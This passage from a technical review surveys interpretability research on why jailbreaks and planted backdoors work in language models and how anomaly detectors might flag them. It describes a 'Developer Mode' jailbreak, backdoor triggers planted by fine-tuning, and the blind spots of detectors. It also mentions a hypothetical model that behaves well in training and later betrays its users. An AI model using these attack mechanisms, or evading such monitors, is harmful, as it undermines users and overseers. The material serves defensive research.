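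LOCA worked about as well when the researchers matched the tokens of the two prompts at random, a result that is harder to reconcile with its explanations. They find this counterintuitive and suggest that nearly every token of a refused request carries a similar safety signal. If so, LOCA's changes may be adding a general signal to refuse rather than restoring what this particular jailbreak removed. Patching from a different refused request would help to test this. Tai's experiments with random noise also show that a repair can succeed without restoring the missing information.

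In Kumar and Ahuja's case study, the jailbreak told Llama to act as if it were in a privileged "Developer Mode", and the request concerned illegal firearms. Two changes at layer 11 were enough to counteract the jailbreak. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, at the template token just before the reply, and the other weakened a feature for requests to write code, at a punctuation mark. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak had weakened the model's representation of harm and led it to treat the request as a programming task.

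At layer 3, the same jailbreak needed five changes, and the features were much harder to interpret than at layer 11. One responds to text about newsletters and website cookies, and another to descriptions of chemical companies. The last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which unexpectedly produced a refusal. Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misread that feature. So LOCA can find changes that work without providing an understandable explanation of the jailbreak, and the clear explanation at layer 11 may be partly due to a lucky choice of layer.

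### Attention heads and neurons

Other teams have looked for the parts of the network that produce a refusal. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined seven kinds of jailbreak on five Llama and Vicuna models. It scored each attention head and MLP by its direct contribution to the logit of a refusing word, such as "Sorry", minus its contribution to that of an agreeing word, such as "Sure".

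In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusals, and one head in layer 26 contributed most to agreement. The same heads stood out in Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned from Llama-2. This suggests that fine-tuning left this part of the mechanism in the same heads.

He and colleagues report that all the jailbreaks suppress the refusal head and strengthen the agreement head, but their figures for Llama-2-7B are more varied than that. They scale the scores so that the refusal head normally scores 1 on a harmful request and the agreement head scores 1 on a harmless one:

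| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Jailbreak using layered fiction (DeepInception) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Jailbreak using an optimised suffix (GCG) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Jailbreak using evolved templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The fiction changes both heads, the suffix changes only the agreement head, and the templates mainly suppress the refusal head. Protecting the refusal head would therefore have no effect on the suffix attack. This is some of the best evidence that jailbreaks work through different mechanisms, assuming these heads are part of the mechanism.

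That assumption still needs testing, because He and colleagues changed nothing in the model. They label the scores in their algorithm "causal effects", but a head's direct contribution to a word measures only what the head itself added. Later parts of the model might cancel that contribution, or other heads might compensate if the head were removed.

They also found that the more a jailbreak shifted the two heads, the more likely a probe was to classify it as safe, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. This is less informative than it seems, because they used the probe's own direction to choose the two words and then chose the heads by their effect on those words. One would therefore expect the two measures to be correlated.

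Kumar and Ahuja note that *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2025) identifies attention heads whose ablation substantially weakens refusal. This shows that refusal depends on those heads, but a jailbreak might work without affecting them.

In *NeuroBreak*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a visual tool that lets security experts explore a model and switch off individual neurons. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five kinds of attack. The tool first ranks neurons by how much they matter when the model refuses a jailbreak. From the top 1%, it keeps only those that are not also in the top 1% for ordinary text, so that switching them off should do little damage to the model's other abilities.

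It then sorts the remaining neurons by comparing them with a harmfulness direction from a probe. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activation. If that vector has a component of −0.4 along the harmfulness direction, a neuron with an activation of 2 adds −0.8 and makes the representation less harmful. If a jailbreak changes the activation to −1, the same neuron adds +0.4 and makes the representation more harmful. One expert found many such "reversal neurons" when comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones.

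An expert switched off the neurons in every layer whose current effect was to push the model away from harm. The safety score (the share of attacks that fail) dropped from 0.6 to 0.2, with little loss of general ability. Switching off the neurons that were pushing towards harm also lowered the score, from 0.6 to 0.5, although it should have made the model safer.

Based on gradients between layers, the expert suggests that some of these neurons activate protective neurons in later layers, but nobody tested this by blocking those connections. Still, the result shows that a neuron's immediate effect can poorly predict its effect on the reply. A defence that suppressed every "harmful" neuron would have made this model slightly worse. The case study doesn't mention switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much of each drop came from general disruption.

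Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the diagnosis was useful for training. They adjusted only 0.2% of the model's parameters and gave extra weight to reversal neurons and the neurons that feed them. This version had the best balance of safety and ability, including when compared with a version that weighted all the selected neurons equally. Training the whole model also reduced successful attacks, but it lowered the model's general ability score from 0.61 to 0.58.

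An earlier attempt had made the model refuse many more harmless requests. The expert reduced these refusals by concentrating on the reversal neurons whose fixed vectors point towards harm. The final tests used new prompts from the same five kinds of attack, so they can't show whether the improvement would carry over to other kinds.

Switching off the neurons identified with one template-based attack sharply weakened the model's defences against two other template-based attacks, but had much less effect on its defence against an attack that rewrites the request. This hints that neurons identified with one type of attack might not matter as much for other types.

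### The case for late MLPs

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, argue that the cause lies mainly in the MLPs of the late layers. They tested six Qwen and Llama models with between one and seven billion parameters, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests that differ in a few words. They replaced one part of the harmful run at a time with its counterpart from the harmless run and measured the indirect effect:

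$$IE(M) = \left|P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}}\right| - \left|P^{*}_{\text{harmful}}(M) - P_{\text{harmless}}\right|$$

Each $P$ is the set of probabilities for the next token, and the star marks the run in which they replaced part $M$. The distance between two sets is the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens, and can't exceed 2. If replacing an MLP reduces the distance from 1.20 to 1.05, the MLP's indirect effect is 0.15.

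The late MLPs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had effects of about that size, but most attention sublayers had almost none. Replacing the attention in the first layer or changing the final layer moved the output further from the harmless run. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that early layers detect whether a prompt is harmful and that failures in late MLPs then lead to harmful content.

Their pairs contain no jailbreaks, so they can't support that conclusion. Chat models normally refuse plain harmful requests, so a change that brings the harmful run closer to the harmless run may be moving it from refusal towards compliance. If so, the late MLPs help to produce the refusal, and suppressing them would make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The experiment still gives some evidence that these MLPs respond differently to harmful and harmless requests.

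The whole-layer results also don't fit the method that Ganguli and Moraffah describe. Replacing all the hidden states at a layer would make the rest of the run identical to the harmless run, so the effect should be equally large at every layer. But they report effects near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the final ones. They must have replaced something narrower, and the correct interpretation of the pattern depends on what they replaced.

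At the finest level, they replaced small blocks of neurons and found that no block had a significant effect on its own. This more naturally suggests that the effect is spread over many neurons, since replacing a decisive neuron should have made a visible difference. They instead take it as confirmation that a very small set of neurons acts as a gate.

### Why the answers differ

The studies asked different questions, as a side-by-side comparison makes clear:

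| Study | Prompts compared | Change to the model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagle and colleagues | harmless prompt and attack | set three features to zero | no effect |
| Kumar and Ahuja | same request, refused and jailbroken | patched single features at single tokens | about 6 to 12 changes restore refusal |
| He and colleagues | harmless, harmful and jailbroken requests | none | a few late heads |
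| Zhang and colleagues | failed and successful jailbreaks | switched off groups of neurons | protective neurons in many layers |
| Ganguli and Moraffah | harmful and harmless requests | replaced layers, sublayers and blocks of neurons | late MLPs |

Early and late components can both be real causes. Suppose an MLP in layer 5 detects a dangerous request, and a head in layer 21 uses that signal to raise the logit of "Sorry". He and colleagues' method would attribute the increase entirely to the head, because it measures only what each component writes directly to the output. For the same reason, it will tend to find late components in any model. Patching could identify either the MLP or the head.

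Another reason LOCA's results depend on depth is that it searches only the layer the researcher selects. The "Developer Mode" jailbreak therefore has one explanation at layer 3 and another at layer 11, though both may describe the same process at different stages. In early layers, LOCA mostly changed the tokens of the request, and in the middle layers it relied more on the template tokens that follow the request. This pattern is consistent with a model that first processes the request and then gathers the result at the positions where the reply begins, but it doesn't show where the jailbreak first took effect.

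The number of causes depends on whether one counts directions, changes or parameters. The 2024 experiments used a single direction, the refusal direction, to induce refusal, but they applied it at every token of the prompt, which can mean 50 to 200 separate changes. LOCA makes fewer changes but uses several directions. Zhang and colleagues' 0.2% of the parameters comes to about 16 million in a model with eight billion.

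The sharpest contrast, between Wagle and colleagues' three failed changes and Kumar and Ahuja's six successful ones, is also smaller than it looks, because LOCA needs at least six changes on average and would probably fail on most jailbreaks if it stopped at three. LOCA picks features by their estimated effect on the output, not by their activity. It can also strengthen a feature that the jailbreak weakened, whereas setting features to zero can only remove what the attack added. If a jailbreak works by suppressing a refusal feature, removing other features may not restore the refusal.

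Finally, Kumar and Ahuja patched only from the refused run into the jailbroken one. They could also copy the same six or so features from the jailbroken run into the refused one. If the model then complied, that would be much stronger evidence that these features caused the jailbreak. If it still refused, LOCA would have found a way to repair the model but not the reason the jailbreak worked.

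## Causes found in backdoors, hallucinations and extreme activations

Backdoors are easier to trace than jailbreaks because the researchers who study them usually know the trigger. They can give the model the same request with and without it, which keeps the subject and most of the wording the same, although the trigger still adds length and strange words.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, removed most of this difference by comparing real triggers with fake ones. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make a Gaperon model continue an English text in French, and another Latin phrase makes it switch to German. For each trigger, the researchers made up ten fake Latin triggers with the same total number of tokens and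 the same number in each word. Patching between a real trigger and a fake one therefore traces the effect of the trigger rather than the effect of unexpected Latin. AbnorDetector's near-perfect backdoor scores come from tests without this control.

### From the trigger to the output

In an early study, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) examined models that switch to toxic language when the input contains a trigger. They found that the MLPs in early layers, together with the embedding, mattered most to the backdoor. They replaced these modules with much simpler matrices, built from the main directions in which each module's activations vary. By adjusting the replacements, they could remove, insert or modify a backdoor.

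Lasnier and colleagues patched Gaperon one layer at a time and found that it also forms its representation of the trigger early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. They then patched individual attention heads and listed the ten that responded most to each trigger, along with a second list of the ten that mattered most when the preceding text really was in French or German.

The lists had three to six heads in common, depending on the model and language, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. The backdoor therefore seems to take over heads that the model already uses to choose its output language. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that looking for unusual activations may miss a backdoor that works through ordinary components.

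That worry is reasonable for the later part of the process, but the model must still recognise the trigger, and this step could look unusual. The overlap also doesn't prove that the shared heads are necessary. Removing them made German continuations much less likely, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest this is because the models were trained on so much French that it is close to a default.

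In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the whole path of the French trigger in the 8B model. Early attention heads combine the trigger's tokens at the position of its last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary probes for language don't detect, and the MLP in the final layer turns it into higher logits for French words. The whole signal goes through the last token's position, but corrupting the whole position to stop the backdoor can also damage the model's normal abilities.

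In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for something smaller to remove. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention and MLP sublayers and on the residual stream, and searched for features that were active at the end of a trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. At layer 15 of the 8B model, features in all three places detected the trigger almost perfectly.

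Only the residual stream features gave much control over the output. Removing them cut the share of triggered prompts continued in French from 82% to 3%, and the share continued in German from 92% to zero. One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but activating it produced French on only 1% of clean prompts, and removing the selected attention features had no effect on triggered prompts. This feature resembles component C in the earlier toy model, which was the best part to monitor although repairing it was not the right fix.

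However, this comparison doesn't rule out that attention causes the backdoor. By layer 15, the early heads have already written their result into the residual stream, so the heads at that layer may only be reading it. Features can also come too late in the model to be the cause. In the last layer, the best French features mostly promoted common French words, and removing them didn't lower the rate of French, which was 71% before and 77% after.

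Stopping a behaviour was also easier than starting it. Activating a single residual stream feature switched 89% of clean prompts to French, but the same approach almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues attribute the German result to the small amount of German in the training data. A defender who tested features only by trying to induce German would have dismissed the ones that controlled the German backdoor.

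The researchers also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know it. At layer 15, these autoencoders distorted the activations so much that the backdoor mostly stopped working before anyone removed a feature. At layer 26, the researchers could test feature removal fairly, and it reduced triggered French from 75% to 39%. However, they still used triggered prompts to pick the features, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

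### How much has to be removed

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked how many attention heads a defender would have to switch off to disable a backdoor. They used fine-tuning to plant three backdoors in each of two models. One made the model label world news as sport, one made it give the same refusal to every question, and one made it answer harmful requests.

To rank the heads, they recorded each head's average output on triggered prompts and inserted it into a run on a clean prompt. A head scored highly if this made the backdoor's output more probable. They then set the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts:

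| Model | Backdoor | Attack success, no heads removed | 8 heads removed | 32 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | wrong label | 100% | 95% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | fixed refusal | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Llama-2-7B | jailbreak | 76% | 12% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | wrong label | 92% | 85% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fixed refusal | 100% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | jailbreak | 79% | 77% | 54% |

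Removing about 3% of the heads reduces attack success by over 90% in only two of the six cases, although the abstract states the result without this qualification, as does the abstract of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version presented at ICML 2026. The ranking method may be partly responsible for the weaker results in the other four cases, because it finds heads that can help start the backdoor, which aren't always the heads it needs.

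Subtracting a "backdoor vector" from the residual stream at one layer and one token position worked better. This vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top 32 heads. At the best layer for each case, attack success fell below 5% for all three Llama backdoors, but only to 25% for Qwen's fixed refusal and 56% for its jailbreak. Vectors built from random heads had little effect.

The main results don't show what either method does to ordinary answers. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the fixed-refusal experiments to find out. The original measure counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained the exact planted sentence, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." After 32 heads were removed from Llama-2, that sentence appeared in 65% of replies. But many of the others began with "We are sorry", and with every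 kind of refusal counted, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time.

Subtracting the vector did restore some useful answers. With the trigger present, 30% of Llama's replies were good, compared with an expected 66%. For Qwen, 21% were good, compared with an expected 74%. The best layer for the intervention also depended on the measure. In Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 was best at suppressing the exact sentence, but subtracting it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

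Removing heads also made replies to normal prompts worse. Qwen's replies began to deteriorate when the author removed just two heads, and it started refusing harmless requests as more were removed. This is one person's unreviewed work on one kind of backdoor. Another language model graded the replies, though the author checked 280 of the grades by hand and found the grader about as accurate as a person. This is still the more informative test, because a user needs an answer and not just a different refusal.

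A single head can matter more than these experiments suggest. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling individual heads in critical layers lowered attack success by 38% to 60%. The researchers disabled each head by making it attend equally to all earlier tokens instead of setting its output to zero, so it still passed on information but could no longer select which tokens that information came from.

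The best removal results come from *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author as *Backdoor Attribution*. SafeSeek gives every neuron a switch and uses gradients to learn which switches to turn off together, rather than ranking components one at a time. A "neuron" here is any single output of a weight matrix, in attention or in the MLPs. Training rewards a setting that makes the model behave normally with and without the trigger, and penalises every neuron removed.

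The researchers tested the result on prompts from collections that they had not used to plant the backdoor:

| Model | Backdoor | Neurons removed | Attack success | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | fixed refusal | 0.42% | 100% to 0.4% | 68.8 to 67.2 | 72.5 to 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | jailbreak | 0.13% | 96.1% to 5.5% | 69.4 to 67.9 | 72.6 to 70.9 |
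| Llama-3.1-8B | wrong label | 0.14% | 100% to 30.1% | 69.7 to 66.4 | 73.8 to 73.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | fixed refusal | 0.18% | 99.6% to 5.5% | 75.5 to 75.7 | 80.3 to 86.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | jailbreak | 0.13% | 89.5% to 6.3% | 76.1 to 74.6 | 86.1 to 82.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | wrong label | 0.08% | 100% to 6.6% | 77.2 to 76.3 | 88.9 to 86.5 |

The loss of ordinary ability never exceeded 3.3 points. The paper also measures how closely the replies match reference answers, which partly answers the LessWrong author's objection. On triggered prompts from the original collection, the Llama model with the fixed-refusal backdoor scored 2.9% before removal and 52.7% afterwards. It had scored 50.1% before the backdoor was planted.

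A defence's effect on the model's ordinary performance has to be reported, because a defence can also disable a backdoor by breaking the model. In one failed variant, the researchers left out a step that keeps each switch fully on or off during training. Attack success still fell to zero, but so did the maths score.

Yu and colleagues' own figures are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that backdoor circuits are separate from the components that provide general ability. They also extracted a small circuit, about 1.7% of Llama's neurons, that can run the fixed-refusal backdoor by itself. Nearly all of those neurons are still in the cleaned model. The neurons the backdoor needs are therefore mostly not the ones that can produce it alone, and most of the circuit seems to serve ordinary purposes as well. That fits the overlap Lasnier and colleagues found. Both approaches need examples with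 the trigger, which a defender who has just downloaded a suspicious model won't have.

### Familiar names and hallucination

Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism for one kind of hallucination by comparing how Claude 3.5 Haiku processes familiar and unfamiliar names. In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this group, while an unfamiliar name strengthens it.

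Suppose the chat format gives the "can't answer" features an input of 3, an unknown name adds 2, and a famous name subtracts 4. For Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the total is 5, so the model declines to name his sport. For Michael Jordan, the total is −1, so the features stay inactive and the model says "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features in the question about Batkin, the model claimed he played chess.

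The same mechanism can go wrong without any interference if the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default refusal.

The circuit explains why the model answers at all, but not why it chooses a particular wrong answer. For the earlier "pickleball" answer, it explains only why nothing prevented that answer outside the chat format. It also explains little about hallucinations in which familiarity isn't the problem, such as when a model has learned a common misconception, misread a document or made a mistake in a calculation.

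An anomaly detector might have trouble catching even the hallucinations that the circuit explains. The features for a familiar name are also active in correct answers, so the model's state could look normal while it invents a paper. A useful warning sign would be the model recognising the person without recalling the fact.

### Extreme activations that belong there

An activation can also be extremely large when nothing has gone wrong. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations in the residual stream can be around 100,000 times larger than others. These activations tend to occur in the same few dimensions, often at the first token, and their values barely depend on what the text is about.

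Setting just four massive activations to zero in Llama-2-7B made the model's predictions collapse. When the same activations were set to their average values instead, the model performed almost exactly as before. The model depends on these values being present but not on their varying with the input, so they act more like constants than information about the text.

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) traces the largest activations in several models to a single weight in an early MLP. This weight produces a huge value in one dimension, which the residual stream carries through the later layers. Removing the weight from Llama-7B reduced its accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, whereas removing thousands of other large weights did little. Restoring the activation without the weight recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, so the weight must have other effects.

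Massive activations are closely linked to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head must still attend to some token when none is relevant. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because they prevent the model from mixing information between tokens too much. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) treats sinks and massive activations as separate phenomena that usually occur together because of how modern transformers arrange normalisation.

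Models differ in how much they depend on massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues tested a wider range of models and found that suppressing these activations doesn't always cause a collapse (*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, 2025).

A large activation is not evidence of an attack, and neither is the damage caused by setting it to zero. *Backdoor Attribution* set the outputs of attention heads to zero, so some of the harm to ordinary answers may have come from removing a constant output that the rest of the model depends on. The LessWrong author suggests repeating the test with the heads' average outputs instead of zeros.

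### Inserting a known anomaly

In all these cases, researchers had to work out where the unusual activity began. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researchers created the anomaly themselves, so they already knew where it began. They added a vector representing a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, at layer 37 of 62. They told the model that this might have happened and asked whether it detected an "injected thought". They tested 500 concepts and included trials with no injection.

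The model detected the injection in about 39% of cases and produced no false positives. Because the researchers knew exactly where each anomaly came from, they could check which later components responded to it and which of those affected the answer.

No single attention head made a noticeable difference. For the 50 heads that seemed most important, reading the residual stream after a head had written to it was no better than reading it before at separating detected concepts from undetected ones. Removing whole attention sublayers also had little effect. Among the MLPs, the one in layer 45 mattered most. Replacing its output with the average from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component that significantly raised detection when researchers patched its output into a run without an injection.

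Using transcoders, the researchers found "gate" features that promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Features in earlier layers respond to an injection by suppressing these gates. As with unfamiliar names, the model has a default answer that it gives unless evidence suppresses it. Returning the top gates to their normal levels during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed levels into runs without an injection made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

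The features that respond to the injection are much harder to identify. There are hundreds of thousands of candidates, many specific to one concept, and removing the top-ranked ones barely changed detection. Removing all of them roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. Removing the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no meaningful effect, although they looked like obvious causes. A search only for features that became more active during an anomaly would also have missed the gates, which become less active.

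An injected vector provides a better test of tracing methods than most real attacks can, but the anomaly is artificial. A jailbreak enters as text and changes the model's state from the first layers onwards, whereas the injected vector first appears halfway through the model. The researchers had also asked the model to look for it. Even then, its success depended heavily on the concept, with a detection rate of 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments".

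## The case for flagging unusual mechanisms without explaining them

Even when researchers plant an anomaly themselves, they may identify only some of the components that respond to it. An operator who can't wait for a full explanation could use mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to answer the easier question of whether the model produced an output in its usual way. If it didn't, the operator can block the output or pass it to someone who will look for the cause.

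An unusual mechanism differs from an unusual activation. A harmless question in Welsh may produce anomalous activations even if the model finds the answer in its usual way. A model may also produce a normal answer through an unusual mechanism.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

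In his example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In all the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. In a new case, the model again predicts a visible diamond, but only because a thief will replace the real one with a fake. The prediction is the same as before, so nobody can detect the theft from it. If a program had an explanation of why the model usually predicts a visible diamond, it could test whether that explanation also covers the new case, without a person having to read the explanation.

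A real explanation would have many parts, some of them possibly bad, because a few trusted examples might involve tampering that nobody noticed. Christiano therefore suggests a cautious score:

$$s(x) = \min_{S\,:\,p(S)\,\ge\,1-\varepsilon} e_S(x)$$

Here $S$ is a set of reasons, $p(S)$ is the share of the trusted behaviour they explain, and $e_S(x)$ is the share of the behaviour on the new input $x$ that they explain. The constant $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on how much of the trusted behaviour could have bad causes.

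Suppose a locked door explains 70% of the trusted cases, a guard explains 29.6%, and an unidentified reason explains 0.4%. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a set of reasons must explain at least 99% of the cases to qualify. Only two sets do, the door with the guard and all three reasons together. If the new prediction depends on the locked door, both sets explain it and the score is 1. If it depends on the unidentified reason, the door and the guard explain none of it and the score is 0. The program can therefore flag the prediction without knowing what the reason is.

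Christiano recommends backdoors as a test, because a backdoored model has two clearly different mechanisms. In the hardest version, the defender would have to commit to a detector before the attacker plants the backdoor. He also suggests natural cases, such as a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The error may occur because the model lacks the fact, or because it predicts that the character doesn't know it.

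### Unusual reasons can be harmless

Christiano saw a serious problem with his proposal. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted examples. On a new input, a thief does try, and the model predicts that a clever defence will stop him. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

His tentative remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, that fact explains both readings, whether or not anyone tried to steal it, but it doesn't explain them when a thief has tampered with both sensors. A detector could therefore look for the earliest event that explains both readings.

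In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher expects constant false alarms, for example whenever a thief uses a slightly different drill. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger situations. The former researcher doubts that the two sides can argue about this properly, because nobody had a working algorithm or a clear idea of what one would look like.

The same post raises a second objection, about a model that behaves well in training only to gain power later. When it betrays its users, it does so for the same reason it behaved well. A detector with a broad definition of the usual reason will miss the betrayal, while one with a narrow definition will flag many harmless cases. Existing backdoors pose a milder version of this problem. The backdoored Gaperon models switch to French partly through attention heads they also use for ordinary French, so whether the mechanism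 counts as unusual depends on which part of it the detector examines.

ARC has since made little progress on the idea. An ARC researcher writes in a later post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture" and that there is no serious evidence for it. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the work aside while it tries to understand why models perform well.

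These criticisms apply to ARC's goal of a principled solution that works in the worst case. A company might still benefit from a detector that approximates the idea, and researchers can test such detectors now.

### Alice and Bob

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes the most thorough test, which was done at the research group EleutherAI. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a character like "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned one like "Bob". The tasks included arithmetic, school science, judging the sentiment of a text, and questions about cities' populations and hemispheres. The faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer, so a model often gives the same answer for both characters, but for different reasons.

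The detectors learned what was normal from trusted examples, which were Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The researchers then tested them on both characters' answers to the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's work only on easy problems.

One of the simplest detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation vector $x$ is from the average of the trusted ones:

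$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the trusted average, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Suppose the vectors have two independent entries that average 0 on trusted prompts, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The vector (3, 0) has a distance of 3, but (0, 10) has a distance of only 1, because the second entry often varies that much.

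Other detectors used attribution features instead of activations. For each attention head, the researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if the head's output were replaced with its average value. These estimates indicate which heads the answer depends on, so they come closer to describing a mechanism than the activations do.

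The table gives the average AUROC, the same measure as LLMScan's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The local outlier factor compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.

| Detector | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
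| Attribution features, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution features, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |

The quantum entropy detector did best, but it had the advantage of examining all the test activations together, though without labels. It looks for directions in which the test data vary much more than the trusted data, and combines the distance along the main one with the Mahalanobis distance. An operator could use it to review a week's logs, but not to judge the first attack as it arrives. Among the detectors that judged one prompt at a time, the best averages were 0.852 on Mistral, using a variant of the attribution features, and 0.762 on Llama.

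The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the scores of the quantum entropy detector:

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication and modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Hemispheres | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.39 |

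Johnston and colleagues report that Llama never learned to treat Bob differently on hemispheres or science questions, so the detector had no faulty reasoning to find and scored low on both. They say they excluded such cases, but 0.791 is the average of all ten Llama scores they published. Without the two low scores, the average would be about 0.86.

The science questions were also flawed, because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Alice's hard answers were therefore unlike the trusted examples too. The detector's score of 0.39 was worse than guessing, meaning it tended to rate Alice as more anomalous than Bob. This is a small-scale version of Christiano's worry about harmless novelty, although the researchers hadn't intended such an extreme shift.

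Attribution features occasionally succeeded where activations failed. On Mistral, when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. But in EleutherAI's *mad research update*, an earlier report on the Mistral experiments, combinations of the two averaged about 0.85, compared with 0.87 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations alone. EleutherAI reports in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

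### What the names gave away

In EleutherAI's original 2023 version of the task, the normal prompts all contained the name "Alice" and the anomalous ones all contained "Bob". The detectors averaged 0.95, but a detector could have succeeded just by noticing that "Alice" was missing.

To rule out this shortcut, Johnston and colleagues used 16 names like Alice and 16 like Bob. The trusted prompts contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts contained twelve others. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar name would now flag the normal test prompts too. With Mistral and the Mahalanobis distance, detection improved only on modular addition and became much worse on many tasks.

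The earlier scores therefore probably came partly from recognising a name rather than faulty reasoning. Similarly, AbnorDetector's backdoor classifier may just recognise the trigger.

Even varied names don't fully remove the problem. Fine-tuning taught the model which names belong to which group, so a detector might tell the groups apart without using any information about how the model reached its answer. The results for modular addition suggest that this can happen. Mistral hardly learned to behave differently for Bob on this task, yet the quantum entropy detector separated the two groups perfectly.

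The results are more encouraging on questions where Alice and Bob agree. The same detector scored 0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama, even though the output can't show which character is answering. It must have used something other than the answer, although that could again have been the name.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when mistakes do little harm, but that both the detectors and the tests need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes settings.

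### Comparing how outputs depend on the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method for detecting anomalies without using activations. The method makes many small changes to the model's weights and measures how each one affects the model's outputs on different inputs. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the model, the same changes should damage both.

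The program starts from the trained weights. At each step, it adjusts them to improve performance on clean examples, adds random noise, and pulls them back towards their original values. It then measures a loss for every input, which is higher the less likely the altered model is to give the original output. After 1,000 steps, each input has a list of 1,000 losses. The score for a new input $x$ is its average correlation with the trusted inputs:

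$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|D_T|} \sum_{z \in D_T} \mathrm{Corr}\left(\ell_z, \ell_x\right)$$

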